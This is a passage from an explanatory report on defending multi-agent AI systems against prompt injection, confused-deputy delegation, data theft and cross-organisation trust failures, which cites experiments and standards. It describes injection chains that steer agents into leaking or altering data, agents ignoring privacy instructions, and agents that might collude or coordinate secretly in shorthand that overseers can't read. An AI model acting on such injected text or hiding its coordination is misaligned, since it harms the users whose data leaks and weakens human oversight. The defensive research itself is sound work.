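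Separate permissions still leave the confused deputy problem, because a weak agent can ask a stronger one to act for it. Shrinking delegation addresses this by giving the second agent no more authority than the first one had. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, defines an agent's authority as *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*), where *R* is the set of resources it may use, *A* the types of action it may take, *D* the classes of data it may handle and *X* the combinations of actions it must not perform. When one agent delegates to another, software combines the first agent's authority with the limits of the second agent's role:

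*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The second agent keeps only the resources, actions and data that appear in both sets, and it must obey the prohibitions from both. Since an intersection can't add anything, no chain of delegations can give an agent a power that was missing at the start. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves a similar result by induction, provided that software outside the agents checks every step. It cites a test in which checking a chain took about 0.22 milliseconds per delegation, so speed shouldn't be a serious obstacle.

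In an example from *DelegateGuard* (2026), an orchestrator has permission to summarise a confidential contract and send the result to the user or to an internal system. It creates a formatting agent that can rewrite the text and send it to the user, but can't open the contract or contact the internal system. If the orchestrator tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the software blocks this before the formatting agent receives any work.

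Shrinking delegation would have blocked the attack that Costello demonstrated on ServiceNow. The agent that read his ticket couldn't change records, so no agent it recruited could have changed them either. The office attack is harder to stop this way because the notification agent needs permission to send messages. The orchestrator would have to grant it a permission as narrow as sending one Slack message to Julie.

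Shrinking delegation therefore depends on choosing the initial permissions well. If they are too broad, dangerous ones may remain after shrinking, and if they are too narrow, an agent further down the chain can't finish its job. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a related problem, in which each agent passes on only part of the user's request. By the end of the chain, a tool may receive valid credentials but no information about what the user wanted. The paper also cautions that shrinking delegation is an idea shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

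Permissions should also expire. In *SentinelAgent* (2026), each delegation comes with a signed token that contains the permitted actions, the expiry time and a cryptographic link to the previous token. Expiry limits how long a stolen token can be used. It also helps when a company stops an orchestrator but its sub-agents keep running, because their permissions run out. Reid and colleagues recommend that orchestrators also pass on the shutdown signal.

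Setting an expiry time on a permission doesn't stop an attack that finishes before then, and it can interrupt a long task. The Frontier Model Forum points out that granting permission for one task and then revoking it is awkward for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day.

### Keeping memories apart

Separate memories limit how far false entries and private information can spread. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate working context for each task and each person the system serves. They cite a study in which models summarising meetings leaked private information about 40% of the time, even when explicitly told not to.

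In *AgentSafe*, Mao, Meng and colleagues (2025) divided each agent's memory into security levels and added a separate store for irrelevant or harmful messages. They tested this with six ordinary agents and one attacker, using four types of attack. On one of their two datasets, the agents resisted 77% to 97% of attacks after five turns, depending on the type of attack, compared with 27% to 50% without the protection. After 50 turns, they resisted 46% to 89% with the protection and 14% to 55% without it.

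The protection weakened most against attackers who impersonated others. Short tests could therefore make it look stronger than it would be in a system that runs for weeks. It also restricts communication. An agent may send messages only to agents at the same or a lower security level, so a web agent couldn't report back to an orchestrator with a higher level.

Isolation can also make agents easier to fool. In Malla and Siby's session theft attack, the file agent saved sensitive data to a file and later uploaded it to the attacker. When it was asked to upload the file, the agent no longer had the context that showed what the file contained. A label on the file would have preserved that information without giving every agent the full history.

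### Handoffs that can't contain instructions

Multi-CaMeL lets a privileged model pass data along without reading it. This doesn't work if the model has to use the data to decide something, such as which product to buy. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, solve this by letting the privileged agent read only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, none of which can contain a sentence written by an attacker.

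They designed three agents this way:

- A shopping agent needs to know what customers think of a product. A quarantined agent reads each review and returns two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged agent sees the median scores and the number of reviews.
- A scheduling agent needs to know when someone is free. The quarantined agent reads that person's emails and returns times from a fixed list of slots.
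- A programming agent needs to fix a bug that a stranger has reported. The quarantined agent returns the type of bug, the likely files and the line numbers. A planner that never sees the report uses these to propose three fixes, and a judge that does see it returns only the number of the best one.

Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists, because a long enough list of numbers could encode a message. With that limit, injected instructions can't reach the privileged agent, so the attack success rate should be zero by design.

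False information can still get through. A dishonest reviewer can get a product a score of 10, and a malicious bug report can point to the wrong lines of code. Jacob and colleagues do not aim to stop this kind of deception. Developers also have to work out which few values the privileged agent needs for each task, and any information that doesn't fit into those values is lost. The programming agent, for instance, has to diagnose much of the bug again from line numbers.

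Restricting what a form's fields can contain matters more than using a form. Cheng and Tsao's summaries had labelled fields, but one contained free text, which explains how injections could leave traces there. The travel-booking form in Reid and colleagues' example would also need restricted fields to keep instructions out.

Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, try a middle ground for longer tasks. One agent explores untrusted material and sends short hints about the next step to a second agent, which takes the privileged actions. Both agents have nearly the same context, so the hints can leave out most of the background. The researchers report that this preserved much of the agents' usefulness and prevented the attacks they tested. A hint can carry more of an attacker's influence than a number can, so the length allowed for hints affects security.

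### Separating proposals from approvals

Banks often require one employee to prepare a large payment and another to approve it. The same separation of duties could stop a compromised agent from carrying out a harmful action alone. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system in which a planner proposes an action, a gate approves or refuses it, an executor carries it out, and an auditor reviews the records.

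On a benchmark of 313 cases, 98.3% of attacks succeeded when actions ran directly, compared with 7.7% under the full system. Removing only the sandbox, which restricted what programs could do on the computer, raised the full system's rate to 30.8%. The full system also wrongly refused 11.1% of harmless tasks.

The gate was ordinary software with fixed rules. Jing also told three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, but they allowed 78.1% of the dangerous operations. When Jing repeated a case, the models gave consistent answers only 49% to 71% of the time.

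Approvals need protection too. Jing's first version approved a description of an action, so an agent could get approval and then replace the file before it ran. Later versions approved the exact contents of the file, and each approval worked only once. The system blocked 77.8% of the relevant attacks before Jing made approvals single-use and 100% afterwards. The audit log lost about 10% of records when two programs wrote to it at once and 31% when eight did, which matters for teams of agents.

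Using a second agent as the approver would be riskier than using a fixed gate. According to an industry analysis cited by Jing, agents can get around separation of duties by routing approvals through each other. An approving agent that trusts the planner's explanation is vulnerable in much the same way as the credential manager that trusted the shopping agent. Jing's experiment didn't test agents working together to defeat the gate.

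Some proposals need a judgement that fixed rules can't make, such as whether a refund is reasonable. For these, developers can run the checker on a different model from the proposing agent, so that the same false belief or attack is less likely to mislead both. The benefit is limited because different models often make the same mistakes.

Mixing models also adds work, since instructions that protect one may do little for another. In Malla and Siby's delegation loop attack, security instructions reduced the success rate from 100% to 8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only from 83% to 67% on GPT-5.2. A company would have to test each model separately and then test them together.

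### The three-property rule

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* turns Willison's "lethal trifecta" into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties within a session:

- it can process untrusted content;
- it can access private data or sensitive systems;
- it can communicate externally or change something.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar rule for "any given agent", but its third property covers only outside communication. The reasoning is sound for a single agent, because an attacker who wants to steal data needs a way to give the agent instructions, data the agent can reach, and a way to get that data out.

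A team of agents can break the rule even when each agent obeys it. Suppose an intake agent reads job applications from strangers, a records agent can open private staff files, and a messenger agent can email people outside the company. Each has only one of the three properties, so each is well within the limit. But if the intake agent sends its findings to the records agent, which sends its answer to the messenger, an applicant's text could lead the team to email a private file to a stranger.

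| Agent | What it can do directly | What it has once messages arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | Read untrusted content | Untrusted content |
| Records agent | Open private data | Untrusted content and private data |
| Messenger | Email outsiders | Untrusted content, private data and outside communication |

OMNI-LEAK exploited a similar combination, with the database and the email tool in the hands of different agents.

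The rule therefore has to cover everything that can reach an agent through other agents, including through shared files and memory. For the whole system, the rule could be that *no group of agents that can influence one another may combine untrusted content, private data and outside communication, unless software outside the models breaks the connection between them*. The software could do this by letting only numbers pass to the records agent or by restricting the messenger to a fixed list of recipients, but an instruction telling the agents to be careful would not be enough.

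This stricter version rules out many useful teams. An assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their accounts and replies to them needs all three properties. Its developers would have to restrict one of the links, for example by letting it reply only to the address on the customer's account.

Muruaga's system enforces a related rule across a whole session. Its software records the types of action the agents have taken and refuses any action that would complete a banned combination. If one agent has read a confidential file, the system can stop another from sending an external message, even though each agent has permission for its own action.

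Suppose that stealing data always requires an agent to read something private and an agent to send something outside, and that this pair is on the banned list. When an agent requests the second action, the first is already on record, so the software refuses. No permitted sequence can therefore steal data, but only if the list covers every such pair and the software checks requests one at a time. If it checked two agents' requests at the same time, each could pass before the other was on record.

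Muruaga tested this by inserting the attacker's chosen action into an agent's run, as if the attack on the model had already succeeded. Data theft succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without protection, depending on the setting and the route, and in none with it. On another benchmark, the system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but removing one pair from its list of banned pairs let 39.9% of them through.

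Most of this evidence comes from single agents. The tests of delegation covered 99 scripted scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, and all of them turned out as expected. The system also doesn't stop an attack split across sessions, because its record resets with each session. One agent could save private data in one session and another could send it out in the next, so persistent memory would need its own labels or restrictions.

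Banning combinations also doesn't help against harm that takes only one action. On the second benchmark, 60.4% of attacks that aimed to cause direct harm still worked. Muruaga's additional check, which compares actions with the declared task, was more useful against such harm. On the first benchmark, the full system reduced attempts to delete things from 38.6% to 4.0% and attempts to manipulate records or bookings from 90.5% to 12.1%.

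With every restriction in force, agents under attack completed substantially fewer ordinary tasks. The share they completed fell by 13.9 percentage points on average, with drops of 4.0 points for travel tasks and 18.8 for banking. Developers can lift a ban before a session starts if the task needs both actions, but the task then loses that protection.

### Asking a person

When Muruaga simulated a person who could approve high-impact actions, the average loss fell from 13.9 to 8.6 points. Human approval can therefore allow some of the work that strict rules would block. It makes most sense for irreversible actions, such as making a large payment or deleting the only copy of a file, because a person can stop the harm even if every agent has accepted the same false claim.

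But real reviewers get tired. Reid and colleagues describe how repeated requests wear down people's attention until they approve by reflex, and how people who rely on automation can gradually lose the skills to check it. The Frontier Model Forum adds that agents working in parallel can make it impractical to review every output, and that people who click through requests may provide only the illusion of oversight. Neither source estimates how many harmful requests tired reviewers approve, and Muruaga's simulation can't show that number either.

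Reviewers also need to see what they are approving. If the notification agent asks for permission to "send the summary", a person may approve without noticing a second recipient. The request should show the exact recipients and contents, and the approval should cover only those, as in Jing's system.

Reid and colleagues recommend automating low-risk, reversible decisions and setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If requests exceed that maximum, the company should slow the agents down or add reviewers. They also suggest slipping known-bad requests into the queue to see how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 19 out of 20 on a quiet day but only 12 out of 20 under a normal load, the approval step is much weaker than its design suggests.

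## What changes when agents belong to different organisations

Most of the defences described so far need an operator who controls every agent. Multi-CaMeL protects a hierarchy only if every agent in it runs the interpreter, and operators can fully clean up an outbreak only if they can reset the infected agents together. A company can meet both conditions for its own agents, but it can't install an interpreter on a supplier's agent, read the supplier's logs or switch the agent off.

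A company also can't reverse an action by itself once it has taken effect at another organisation. If its agent commits to a purchase or sends private records to a supplier, the company has to rely on the supplier's cooperation, a contract or a court to undo the damage, which takes far longer than the agent took to act.

### Three tiers of governance

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid and colleagues' August 2026 report for the Australian government, classifies systems by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents.

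| Tier | Rules the agents share | Who can act | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation's own rules | That organisation, across the whole system | A ServiceNow orchestrator that coordinates specialised agents across a company's departments |
| Federated governance | An agreement between organisations, or a platform's terms | Each organisation for its own agents, and the platform or the parties to the agreement for what passes between them | Contributors' coding agents working on a shared open-source codebase, under its maintainers' review |
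| Open environments | None that bind every agent | Each organisation for its own agents, and whoever runs voluntary services such as identity registries | A personal agent that checks its user in to flights and deals with companies' customer-service systems |

In the federated tier, a marketplace can require a common message format, test the participants' agents together and suspend an agent that misbehaves. In an open environment, nobody has that power over every agent. A company can still limit its own agent to a narrow job, such as helping customers choose from a catalogue. If it wants a more flexible agent, it must rely on voluntary standards, and Reid and colleagues consider the services that would support those standards largely immature.

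Reid and colleagues treat a company and its vendor as jointly deploying one agent, so buying an agent from a vendor doesn't by itself take the company out of the first tier.

### When the customer sends an agent

A company can leave the first tier without changing its own system. Suppose it runs a support chatbot that can look up orders and issue small refunds, and has tested it only in conversations with people. A customer then tells an AI browser, a web browser with a built-in agent, to get a refund. The chatbot is now dealing with a second agent, with its own instructions and weaknesses, that the company doesn't control and may not know about. If that agent has read a planted instruction on another website, it could pass the instruction on to the chatbot.

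The two agents move to the federated governance tier if the customer has logged in, accepted the company's terms and can be relied on to follow them. Otherwise they move to the open environment tier.

The company can't reliably prevent this. It could offer separate interfaces for people and agents, but an agent can use the wrong one, and capable agents can increasingly solve the puzzles that websites use to tell people from software. Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters the later tiers by choosing to operate there, but their warning about customers' agents shows that someone else can make that choice for it. It's safer for a company to assume that any public-facing agent will eventually meet other agents, and to limit what that agent can do accordingly.

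### Seven challenges between organisations

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, describe what can go wrong when agents with different owners work together. Four of their challenges concern the agents' behaviour:

- **Unvetted dynamic grouping.** Agents form temporary teams, which may include a newcomer that nobody has checked.
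- **Collusion control.** Operators have to tell harmful collusion from the cooperation they want.
- **Conflicting incentives and goals.** An agent may put its owner's interests ahead of the shared task.
- **Distributed self-tuning misalignment.** Agents that learn from each other across companies may drift towards a goal that nobody chose.

The other three concern data:

- **Cross-domain provenance obscurity.** Each company has only part of the record, so nobody can trace a decision back to its source.
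- **Cross-domain context bypass.** An outsider combines harmless answers from several agents into something that no agent would have been allowed to reveal.
- **Inter-domain confidentiality and integrity.** Hiding data from the agents that process it can make it hard to prove what they produced.

Ko and colleagues urge the field to pause large-scale deployment until basic protections exist against all seven challenges. But their position paper supports the challenges with plausible scenarios rather than experiments of its own. Other research gives some support to three of them.

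One risk is unvetted grouping, where agents form a team without checking who joins. For example, agents from several relief agencies might team up after a flood, and a compromised agent might join and argue confidently for sending supplies to the wrong town. Kraidia and colleagues (2026), whom Reid and colleagues cite, added one persuasive adversary to debates between agents. The group's accuracy fell by 10 to 40 percentage points, and more than 30% of the agents moved towards a false answer. The relief agencies would therefore have reason to check a new agent before letting it take part, and a majority vote among the agents wouldn't be a safe substitute.

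Conflicting incentives can cause harm even without an attacker. In simulations by Piatti and colleagues (2024), agents shared a renewable resource, such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, they usually depleted it quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. Agents from rival companies could do the same to a shared reservoir. If one company told its agent to use less, it would mostly leave more for the others, so the limit has to apply to everyone. But these were 2024 models in a simple simulation, and agents explicitly told to conserve might do better.

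Ko and colleagues give an example of context bypass. A contractor asks a company's payroll agent for the highest salary in the AI research department, then asks its human resources agent who earns the most there. Each answer might be acceptable alone, but together they reveal one person's exact salary. Reid and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which agents told to keep information private often revealed it anyway, for example by explaining their decisions.

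Ko and colleagues propose a "firewall" model that reads the whole conversation across agents and blocks answers that are unsafe in combination. This could work for the payroll and human resources agents, since they have the same owner. If the agents belonged to different companies, each company would have to let the firewall read its agent's conversations, which might expose more than the contractor's questions did.

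### What A2A and MCP check

Agents from different companies need a common way to communicate. Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced by Anthropic in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), introduced by Google in 2025, lets agents find each other and exchange tasks. An A2A agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its skills, its web address and the kinds of login it accepts.

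Both protocols mostly reuse the web's existing security. The table describes the versions published in 2025.

| Check | What the protocols offer | What they leave to the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: who is calling? | Encrypted connections and standard web logins; A2A cards can also carry a signature | Deciding whose logins and signatures to accept, and finding out who is behind an agent |
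| Authority: what may it do? | Support for OAuth, a standard way to give software limited access to an account | Setting the permissions, and checking that the user wanted this particular action |
| Content: is the message true and safe? | A common message format | Checking claims, and keeping instructions apart from data |
| Revocation: is the permission still valid? | Support for access tokens that expire | Cancelling permissions early, and checking them again before acting |

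MCP also makes authorisation optional, so a company can follow the protocol correctly and still have a tool that anyone can use.

Identity is harder to establish than web logins make it seem. A website's certificate shows that an agent has reached a particular web address, but not that the business there is honest. Let's Encrypt, a free and automated service, made these certificates nearly universal. Reid and colleagues point out that agents have no widely trusted equivalent linking each one to a responsible person or company.

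Without that link, an agent with a bad reputation can return under a new name or invent its own supporters. Creating many false identities in this way is called a Sybil attack. For example, if a supplier's agent has ten genuine reviews, four of them good, and its owner adds 90 fake good reviews, the share of good reviews rises from 40% to 94%. If the reputation system could trace all 90 to one owner and count them as a single review, the share would be only 45%. On Moltbook, the social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. Someone who runs many agents isn't necessarily deceiving anyone, but the number of agents that agree is a poor measure of how many people do.

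Payment companies can fill part of this gap. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks involved see that an agent is making a purchase for a cardholder. It does not show the shop whether the cardholder wanted that item.

Companies can also check a tool's signature, although a signed tool may still return an attacker's text. Such checks are increasingly needed because AI is writing more of these tools. Reid and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute study in which the share of MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

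Revocation may be the hardest check to extend across companies. A company that cancels an agent's credentials has no reliable way to tell everyone who might still accept them. Credentials that expire quickly reduce the problem, but an agent that runs for weeks must then keep renewing them.

### One purchase across two companies

Reid and colleagues give an example of a purchase that goes wrong because an agent relies on an old spending limit. A slightly extended version shows where each check can fail:

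1. **Authority.** A manager lets a buying agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, but meant to type $10,000. The software enforces the limit it has, so it can't catch the mistake.
2. **Identity.** The buying agent finds a supplier's sales agent in a public directory. The connection is secure and the agent card has a valid signature, but the supplier's good reviews could still be fake.
3. **Authority again.** The sales agent checks the buying agent's access token. The token shows that the agent may place orders, but not what the manager wanted or how much the agent may spend.
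4. **Content.** The agents agree on a price of $15,000 and delivery on "03-07-2026". The buyer's software reads this as 7 March and the supplier's as 3 July. The message is in the correct format, so neither agent notices.
5. **Revocation.** During the negotiation, the manager spots the mistake and lowers the limit to $10,000. The buying agent checked its limit only at the start, so it completes the purchase anyway.
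6. **Attribution.** The sales agent passes the order to a warehouse agent, which ships the hardware. When the manager complains, each company has records of only its own half of the exchange.

No attacker was involved, and every message could have had a valid signature. The buyer could have prevented the overspending by making its agent check the limit again just before committing. Reid and colleagues also suggest that both agents first confirm the terms in a structured form. That would catch the misunderstanding about the date only if the form spelled out the month, since two agents can confirm "03-07-2026" and still mean different days.

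A cooling-off period would give the manager time to cancel, but it would slow every purchase. If the sale took place in a marketplace, the manager could also use the marketplace's dispute process. An open environment may have no such process.

### Working out who is responsible

Reid and colleagues argue that every agent should have an identifiable person or organisation accountable for its actions. Inside one company, investigators can combine the logs of all the agents. To do the same across companies, they need a shared way to identify agents, a log that nobody can secretly alter, and each company's signed records of what its own agents did. The signatures stop a company from later denying that it made a record, but the record could still be false.

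Even complete records may not show what caused a decision. In a scenario from Ko and colleagues, one company's agent acts on a false claim from another company's compromised agent. The first company's records show the action, but not where the claim came from.

Ko and colleagues consider this especially hard to solve because a language model blends all its inputs, so its output no longer has a label for each source. This is true inside the model, but software outside it can track sources, as multi-CaMeL does with labels. For this to work between companies, both would need compatible software, and each would have to trust the other's labels, since a dishonest company could remove a label before sending the data.

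Tracing a harmful action doesn't settle who should pay for it. In the purchase example, the manager typed the wrong limit, the buyer's developers didn't make the agent check it again, and the supplier accepted the order without confirming it. A contract can divide the losses in advance, but companies in an open environment may not have one. Reid and colleagues leave it to legal scholars and regulators to determine how existing law applies to agents.

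### What the standards cover

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has a top ten for applications built on agents. Several entries apply directly to agents from different companies, including abuse of identity and privileges when agents delegate work, insecure communication between agents, compromised tools from outside suppliers, and failures that spread from one agent to the next. OWASP's recommended controls include signed messages, short-lived credentials and a check before each tool call. A company can apply these to its own agents, but signed messages between companies also require the other company to sign.

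NIST, the US standards agency, was at an earlier stage in 2026. It asked for public comments on agent security in January and published a concept paper in February on how existing identity and authorisation standards could apply to agents. Its older guidance is more general. Its 2024 generative AI profile, for example, lists prompt injection as a risk but has no controls for verifying a chain of trust between agents.

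*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a response to NIST's request, compared 16 sets of guidance. The researchers first described in detail how multi-agent systems work. They then had a generative AI model look for threats in each part and explain why each threat differed from those facing a single model. This produced about 1,700 candidates. After a first review by a certified professional, the researchers organised the threats into 193 items in nine categories. They scored each set of guidance on every item, giving 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 for a specific remedy.

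OWASP's guidance on agents, which includes the top ten and four other documents, came first. It scored at least 2 on 126 of the 193 items (65.3%) but had a specific remedy for only 28. A US Defense Department toolkit for generative AI and ATFAA-SHIELD, a framework written for agents, tied for second at 62.2%. NIST's general risk framework scored 48.7%, and the lowest score was 6.2%.

The weakest category was non-determinism, meaning that an agent can respond differently to the same input, with an average score of 1.23. The lowest possible score is 1, so at most 23% of the scores in that category were above the minimum. This gap matters between companies because a partner's agent that behaves well in a joint test may behave differently later. The next weakest categories were data leakage (1.34) and the exploitation of trust between agents (1.37).

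The comparison is useful for finding gaps, but the percentages don't measure how much protection each set of guidance provides. Every item counts equally, whether it describes a common attack or a remote possibility, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the items are plausible threats, not confirmed weaknesses. AI made it easy to produce a very long list, but some entries have little to do with security. One describes an organisation's support agents disagreeing about whether to verify a customer's identity before helping. One of the five items that no guidance covered was a catch-all for "other" ways to exploit trust, which would be hard for any guidance to address specifically.

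The averages are also low partly because several of the documents the researchers chose are general guides to AI from 2021 to 2023, before agents were common. A company choosing guidance today would do better to start with OWASP's, which scored highest on identity and provenance, then add its own rules for what partners must prove and when it will cut them off.

### Openness, privacy and traceability

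Stricter rules between companies also have drawbacks. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues distinguish trade-offs between security and usefulness from trade-offs between different kinds of security.

Agents that can communicate in ordinary language can take on new tasks with unfamiliar partners, but the same freedom gives attackers more ways to influence them. Fixed message formats are safer and easier to check, but they work only for tasks that someone planned for. According to Reid and colleagues, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also see a tension between efficiency and human oversight. Agents that work together for a long time may develop shorthand that saves time but that people can't read. A full record of their messages would then be of little help to an investigator. Agents may also be able to coordinate secretly in messages that look harmless.

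Privacy and traceability can conflict. In a scenario from Ko and colleagues, a patient sends encrypted medical scans to agents run by several companies. The agents process the scans without being able to read them and return an encrypted prescription that only the patient can open. The patient could then change the dose and take the altered prescription to a pharmacy. The companies couldn't confirm the original dose because they never saw the prescription. Keeping a readable copy could have let them expose the fraud, but it would have taken away the privacy that the system was meant to provide.

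Some methods avoid part of this conflict by letting an agent prove one fact without revealing the rest. For instance, a buying agent could prove that it has enough money for a purchase without disclosing its owner's bank balance. Proving that a series of agents processed encrypted data correctly is much harder. Ko and colleagues report that current methods often need orders of magnitude more computing and communication than ordinary processing, and the overhead grows as more agents take part.

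Linking every agent to a verified owner would make fake reviews and abandoned identities much easier to detect, but it could also let companies track whom an agent works for and what that person buys. A registry could reduce this risk by confirming that an agent has a verified owner and revealing the owner's name only in a dispute. The companies would then have to agree on who runs the registry and who can order it to disclose a name, and in an open environment nobody has the authority to decide that for everyone.
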